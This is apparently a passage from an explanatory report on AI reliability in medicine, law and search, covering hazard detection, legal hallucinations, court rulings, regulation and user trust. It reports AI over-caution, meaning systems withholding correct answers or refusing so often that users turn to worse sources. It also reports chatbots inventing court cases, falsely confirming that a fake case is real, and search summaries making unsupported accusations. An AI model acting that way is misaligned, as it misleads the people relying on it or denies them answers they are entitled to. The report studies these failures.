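Retrieval didn't close the gap. In this study it meant showing the model eight similar messages that doctors had already labelled, rather than medical documents. The researchers also tried it on 41 messages that doctors had written for testing. The table gives the sensitivity of three models on both sets:

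| Model | Scripted messages, no retrieval | Scripted messages, retrieval | Real messages, no retrieval | Real messages, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.297 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.261 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.296 | 0.741 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

Retrieval seemed to nearly solve the problem in tests on scripted messages, but on real messages it made Claude and GPT-5.5 miss more hazards, although they also raised fewer false alarms. Basu and colleagues suggest that the search found less helpful examples for real messages, which contained slang three times as often as the scripted ones.

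Combining flags from Claude and Gemini didn't close the gap either. Flagging a message if either model did gave a sensitivity of 0.297 and a specificity of 0.869. Requiring both to flag it almost eliminated false alarms, with a specificity of 0.996, but caught only three of the 165 hazards, a sensitivity of 0.018.

Some other rules caught far more hazards. The table below scales the results to 1,000 messages, about 82 of which contain a hazard. The last column adds 1 for each false alarm and 25 for each missed hazard, the ratio the researchers used to train one of their tools. It assumes that a clinician who reads a message always recognises the hazard. The "word classifier" is a simple statistical model based on the words in the message.

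| Rule for sending a message to a clinician | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Claude and Gemini flag it | 1.5 | 81 | 4 | 2,029 |
| Either Claude or Gemini flags it | 24.5 | 58 | 120 | 1,570 |
| Word classifier, threshold set for 85% sensitivity | 70.5 | 12 | 659 | 959 |
| At least two of the 13 tools flag it | 77.5 | 5 | 801 | 926 |
| Send every message | 82.5 | 0 | 918 | 918 |
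| Word classifier, original threshold | 80 | 2.5 | 833 | 895 |

The 13-tool rule treats the tools' verdicts as an uncertainty signal and clears a message only if at most one tool flags it. It caught 94% of the hazards but sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician. About one in 24 of the messages it cleared still contained a hazard, compared with one in 12 overall. The signal was therefore informative, but at a ratio of 25 to 1 the rule was slightly worse than having a clinician read everything.

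Only the word classifier at its original threshold beat reading every message, and its narrow margin depends on five missed hazards in the full test. The ranking also depends on the weight given to a missed hazard relative to a false alarm. If a missed hazard counted as 20 false alarms, all three high-sensitivity rules would beat reading every message.

The language models might do better in a different setup. They saw one message at a time, couldn't ask questions, and returned only a yes or no, so the researchers had no score threshold to lower. But they missed most of the hazards even though the prompt instructed them to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. Basu and colleagues cite another test, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which a consumer chatbot treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

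### Legal research tools

Lawyers face a similar trade-off between false answers and missing ones, and several companies sell research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

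Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were less reliable, even though it gave far fewer of them. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, so roughly one in five of its complete answers was a hallucination. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60% of questions, so more than 40% of its complete answers were hallucinations. Westlaw's tool answered 42% of questions accurately and hallucinated on 33%, so about 44% of its complete answers were hallucinations.

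Magesh and colleagues point to features of law that make retrieval difficult. A search can return a case on the right subject that comes from the wrong jurisdiction or that a later court has overturned. Such a case would count as sufficient context because it supports a definite answer, but that answer would be wrong for the client.

The tools date from 2024 and their makers have since changed them, but newer models still have trouble matching claims to sources. In the HALLUHARD conversations described earlier, about a third of the legal claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 lacked proper support even with web search.

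### Invented citations in court

Some false citations have reached judges. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers submitted a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received a false confirmation, which was no substitute for searching a legal database. Any such search would have shown that the decisions did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

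Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. This shows that the problem is widespread, but we can't calculate an error rate from it because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The database also omits inventions that no judge or opponent noticed. A rising total could reflect more use of AI, more errors or closer checking.

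Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch, because a program can check whether a citation exists. Detecting that a real case doesn't support the argument takes a lawyer's time, and such databases probably undercount these errors.

### Liability for an AI-generated answer

The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, but a search engine's errors can harm someone who never used the system. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich decided a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies had objected to overviews that connected them with scams, hidden subscriptions and digital content that stayed locked after customers paid for it. They argued that the system had confused them with unrelated companies.

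Google replied that the feature only summarised other people's websites and that a search engine is liable only after it learns of an obvious violation. It also pointed to customers' complaints about the publishers. The court rejected most of this defence. It treated the overviews as Google's own content, so Google couldn't rely on the EU rules that protect hosts and search engines. The court banned Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

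The overviews linked to sources, but retrieval hadn't prevented the error. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, one of the court's reasons was that the overviews contained claims found in no source. Checking whether the retrieved text supported each claim about that particular company might have caught them. It probably wouldn't have been enough to check that the text contained an answer, because pages about another company's scams contain many relevant details.

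The law isn't settled. The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google was set to appeal it, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Four days after that ruling, a regional court in Berlin rejected trademark and competition claims brought by a company in a perfume group over AI-generated content on imitation fragrances (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison of the two decisions by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin court saw the summaries as information from other websites rather than the operator's own statements. The cases involve different areas of law, so both outcomes could stand.

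If other courts follow the Munich ruling, operators will have more reason to withhold doubtful claims about named companies and people. Without liability, a false accusation may cost the operator very little, so an operator that considers only its own costs would require too little confidence before making one. A search engine also loses little by abstaining, because it can still show the ordinary links. Grünecker warns that broad liability could make operators too restrictive, which could deprive customers of accurate warnings about real scams.

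The Munich court also expected operators to check a disputed claim against its sources after a complaint, even if the violation wasn't obvious. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and on 24 February Google was still asking for more information. Such checks can correct an error after publication, but they don't replace a decision to abstain beforehand.

### What regulators require

Medical-device regulators can demand evidence on both kinds of error before a tool goes into use. Basu and colleagues took their benchmark from IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease and the first autonomous AI diagnostic device that the US regulator authorised. Its trial had to show sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, and the system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Those minimums applied to one disease and one kind of image. A comparable trial is much harder to design for a chatbot,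 which may receive questions about any disease.

Many tools for clinicians don't have to pass such a trial. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Citations to retrieved guidelines help a developer meet this condition, but only if the sources support the recommendation and the doctor has time to read them. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

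The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU device law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum. It also requires their instructions to state how accurate they are and how the provider measured this. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, understand their limits and override their output. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

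The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Even when they do, a provider could state a single average accuracy without showing how many correct answers the system withholds or how it performs for patients with kidney failure. A general search engine may also fall outside the high-risk category. In the Munich case, the court found that under the Act the publishers could at most complain to a supervisory authority, so they had to rely on ordinary German law.

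### What deployed systems leave unmeasured

Evidence from actual use is scarce. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies published up to April 2026. Only nine (11%) involved real clinical work, and the rest used benchmarks, past records or simulations. Nine studies described monitoring after deployment, and six were controlled trials. More studies (44) specified human oversight.

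None of the medical experiments described here followed patients to see whether a confidence score, retrieval or an abstention prevented harm. The test by Basu and colleagues included a system already in use, but they ran it on stored messages. Their results show how many messages each rule would have sent to clinicians, but not how quickly clinicians would have replied or whether they would have missed a hazard among hundreds of false alarms.

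Over-caution is hard to see in ordinary records. A wrong dose may lead to an incident report, but a correct dose recommendation that the system withheld usually leaves no trace, and a patient whom a chatbot sends to hospital unnecessarily may never find out. To measure over-caution, a hospital would have to keep the withheld answers and have experts check a random sample. A legal research company could do the same with the questions its tool refuses. Without these checks, a lower error rate may only mean that the system has stopped answering difficult questions.

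## How people respond to confident answers, warnings and refusals

A low confidence score prevents harm only if the person reading the answer notices it, understands it and acts on it. If people noticed 80% of warnings, understood 80% of those they noticed and acted on 80% of those they understood, only 51% of warnings would change a decision. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes Open Data Institute research on why people follow wrong automated advice. Some overlook signs of an error, and others think the system's judgement is better than their own.

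People over-trust a model when they accept answers they should have checked, and are over-cautious when they reject answers that were right. A warning that makes people doubt everything reduces over-trust but increases over-caution, so researchers testing a warning have to count both kinds of mistake.

### What people infer from the wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own. In their experiments, 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities.

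That hidden score separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for the three models. The participants' estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, and on average they overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

The researchers then had the models write "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the models' confidence. After the experiment, they looked at only the cases where the phrase matched the model's confidence, and participants' estimates were better in those cases. In a real system, people might learn that the phrases are reliable and give them more weight.

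Better estimates didn't lead to better answers, however. On multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answer. Out of 1,000 questions, they therefore rejected about 180 of the model's answers, including about 70 right ones, and got about 60 right themselves. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the reader can't find a better one.

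### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

AI help reduced the share of people who said "I don't know" from 44% to 3%, lowered accuracy from 27% to 9%, and raised confidence from 30% to 76%, according to a Chinese newspaper article by 克莉斯汀 (2026), *守住审慎判断底线 “AI幻觉”正干扰我们的判断力*. The figures come from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which describes five experiments with 3,132 participants in total.

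All three pairs of figures are in the paper, but they don't describe one experiment:

- The fall from 44% to 3% is a share of answers, not people, and comes from an experiment with 310 participants.
- The accuracy figures, 27.5% and 9.2%, combine groups from several experiments that had no money at stake.
- The confidence figures are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, from an experiment in which "I don't know" fell only from 17% to 1%.

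Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose the questions because this model nearly always got them wrong. They didn't tell the model to mislead anyone, but in the later experiments they reused wrong answers it had already given. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a search engine's summary.

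In three experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know":

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Right answers, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2: confidence ratings, no money at stake | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
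| 2: confidence ratings, money at stake | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at every question | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4: automatic AI answers, no money at stake | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4: automatic AI answers, money at stake | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The fall in accuracy depends on the choice of questions, since correct advice would have raised accuracy. The fall in "I don't know" answers probably applies more widely, but the researchers haven't tested whether it is as large when the AI is usually right. The experiments also can't measure over-caution, because participants saw almost no correct advice to reject.

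In the third experiment without money at stake, the AI's answers raised the share of wrong answers people gave from 40% to 87%. Of this 47-point rise, 30 points came from fewer "I don't know" answers and 17 from fewer right answers. Some people must have dropped a right answer, or not tried to find one, because the AI offered a wrong one.

Guessing is reasonable when errors aren't penalised, as on some benchmarks for models. In the third experiment, a guess was worthwhile for participants with money at stake only if it had more than a 50% chance of being right. Those with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question.

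### Scores and highlighted words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing uncertainty to 192 people without medical jobs. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, whose answers were right on four and wrong on four. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. The control group saw no uncertainty information:

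| Display | Right AI answers rejected | Wrong AI answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 47.2% | 65.7% |
| One score | 23.2% | 56.3% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 18.4% | 50.6% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 11.9% | 58.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often overall, but the study found no evidence that any display helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The estimates for wrong answers are uncertain, since the paper's text gives 51.7% for the control group instead of 47.2%. The scores may partly explain these results, because the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident ones that models commonly produce.

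Half the model's answers in this set of questions were wrong, which also affects which display looks best. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people respond at the rates in the table. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a right answer ended up with the wrong one. People would make about 209 mistakes without a display and 165 with highlighted words, but only 100 if they always agreed with the model. A display can therefore seem to improve decisions just by making people agree with the model more often. To rule this out, a hospital should report over-trust and over-caution separately.

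Showing uncertainty can also lead people to check answers less. People who saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without outside sources. But accuracy did not improve, so the diagram may only have made the answers seem already checked.

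The choice of words can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. According to research cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a numerical score can bring trust closer to a model's accuracy without improving decisions, because people still can't tell which of the answers with the same score are wrong.

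### Citations that look convincing

Unlike a score, a citation gives readers something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with 46 doctors, who each answered 16 dermatology questions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system, with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

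The important cases are those where either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the doctor was wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong and the doctor was right: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

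When doctors found a citation supportive, they were less often over-cautious about CORA's answer but much more often over-trusting. They had good reason to consider citations, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors rating a question found a supportive citation, and 66% of the time otherwise. But a passage about the right disease and drug can look supportive without showing that the answer is correct.

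The 65% figure comes from only 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 83%. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been plausible enough for doctors to accept without any citation, and that plausibility may also have made the passages look supportive.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports that Kim and colleagues found in another study that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. This doesn't contradict the CORA results, because a source helps when the reader can see that it doesn't support the answer and does harm when it appears to support a wrong one. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions of the first kind.

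Explanations offer less protection. In the same review of earlier work, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

### General warnings about AI

Many chatbots show the same warning under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared that warning with a set of cards, each describing a specific risk and giving an example conversation about health. Of the 500 participants, 384 saw the cards and 116 saw only the general warning.

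The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a 5-point scale, where 1 was the lowest score. Cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones, while explaining how language models work had no clear additional effect. The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. The average confidence rating was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the usual line.

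The study didn't test whether participants accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so lower trust could mean less over-trust, more over-caution or both. It also can't show whether the line "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because every group saw it.

A general warning also can't help a reader tell which answers are wrong, because it appears with every answer, like the constant 90% confidence described at the start.

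### When a system declines or hands over too often

People may learn to ignore warnings and refusals if earlier ones turned out to be unnecessary. None of these experiments measured this warning fatigue, which would require following the same people over weeks of use. The participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* saw eight answers, and the doctors using CORA saw 16.

Users can also reword a question until they get an answer. If a model declines a question 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks four times has a 59% chance of getting an answer. Asking repeatedly doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. A system could avoid this by continuing to decline until the user adds relevant information, such as a patient's weight.

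The pressure can also come from an expert. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested conversations in which a clinician defends a diagnosis that the model didn't choose. As the title indicates, the clinician's input can steer a model toward either kind of recommendation. Such tests show how models respond to pressure, but not how often users apply it.

People who get no answer may also turn to a worse source. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer scored −9, declining was better than giving an answer with a 70% chance of being right, which had an expected value of −2.0. But if the user then follows a forum post with a 60% chance of being right, the expected value is −3.0, so refusing made things worse. If the user instead calls a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, the expected value is 0.5.

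Zhou and colleagues measured part of this effect. After seeing the risk cards, people shifted their preference from AI towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but still preferred AI for emotional companionship. Participants rated only how comfortable they felt, and the researchers didn't check whether searching would have given them better information. The search results they had in mind could range from a drug regulator's page to a Reddit post.

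Reviewers may also tire when a system sends them too many cases. In the test on Medicaid messages described earlier, the rule that sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician caught only seven more hazards than one that sent about 730. If tired reviewers missed one hazard in ten under the first rule and none under the second, that advantage would disappear. Basu and colleagues didn't measure reviewers' attention, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

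### What a single reply can't show

Users usually see only one reply, so they can't tell whether the chatbot would answer differently the next day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then examined repeated replies to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

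Full Fact found that many chatbot answers were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. The findings show that these failures happen in ordinary use, but a handful of cases is too few to give a reliable error rate.

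Rojas (2026), *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model in *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions described earlier, scored 92.4% for getting them right every time. Suppose a chatbot answers a question wrongly on one day in ten. Someone who asks once has a 10% chance of a wrong answer and no sign that the reply might differ on another day. Comparing replies from two days gives them an 18% chance of seeing a disagreement and a 1% chance of getting two wrong answers, if the errors are independent. The comparison would not reveal an error that the model repeats every day.

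Showing such disagreements may help, because Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when those answers contained visible inconsistencies. A system that already samples several answers to compute its confidence could show the user two conflicting doses instead of a confidence score. The user would still need a way to find out which dose is right.

### Designs that improved people's decisions

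The largest improvement came from CORA. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% on their own to 82.6% after they saw its answers and citations. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Always accepting CORA's answer would have given an accuracy of about 87.5%, so the doctors lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching its mistakes. For an individual patient, though, a doctor's ability to resist a wrong answer can matter more than average accuracy.

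The 11.8-point gain may not have come entirely from the citations, or even from CORA, because every doctor answered twice and no group reconsidered without help. By the published counts, CORA had also got six of the 23 abandoned answers right, so doctors sometimes changed their minds for other reasons. The study also used only questions for which CORA's search had found apparently sufficient text, about 45% of the original set.

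Other trials with doctors give mixed results. *AI Consilium* cites one in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, diagnosis improved whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may therefore matter less than it seems.

In the film experiments, putting money at stake also raised the accuracy of people with access to wrong AI advice, by 5.5 to 7.3 percentage points. In the third experiment, it cut their wrong answers from 87% to 76%. Participants asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The most they could gain or lose was $0.60, so larger stakes might have a larger effect. But payments can't give people knowledge they lack, and most answers were still wrong.

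Chanda and colleagues propose designs to address the weakness they found. A system could warn doctors when its search returned weak evidence, show whether a source establishes the answer or only covers the same subject, and require a check before a doctor changes an answer. In the cefepime case, the check could be whether the cited dosing rule applies to a patient whose creatinine is still rising. Nobody has yet measured whether these designs would reduce over-trust without making doctors reject more correct answers.
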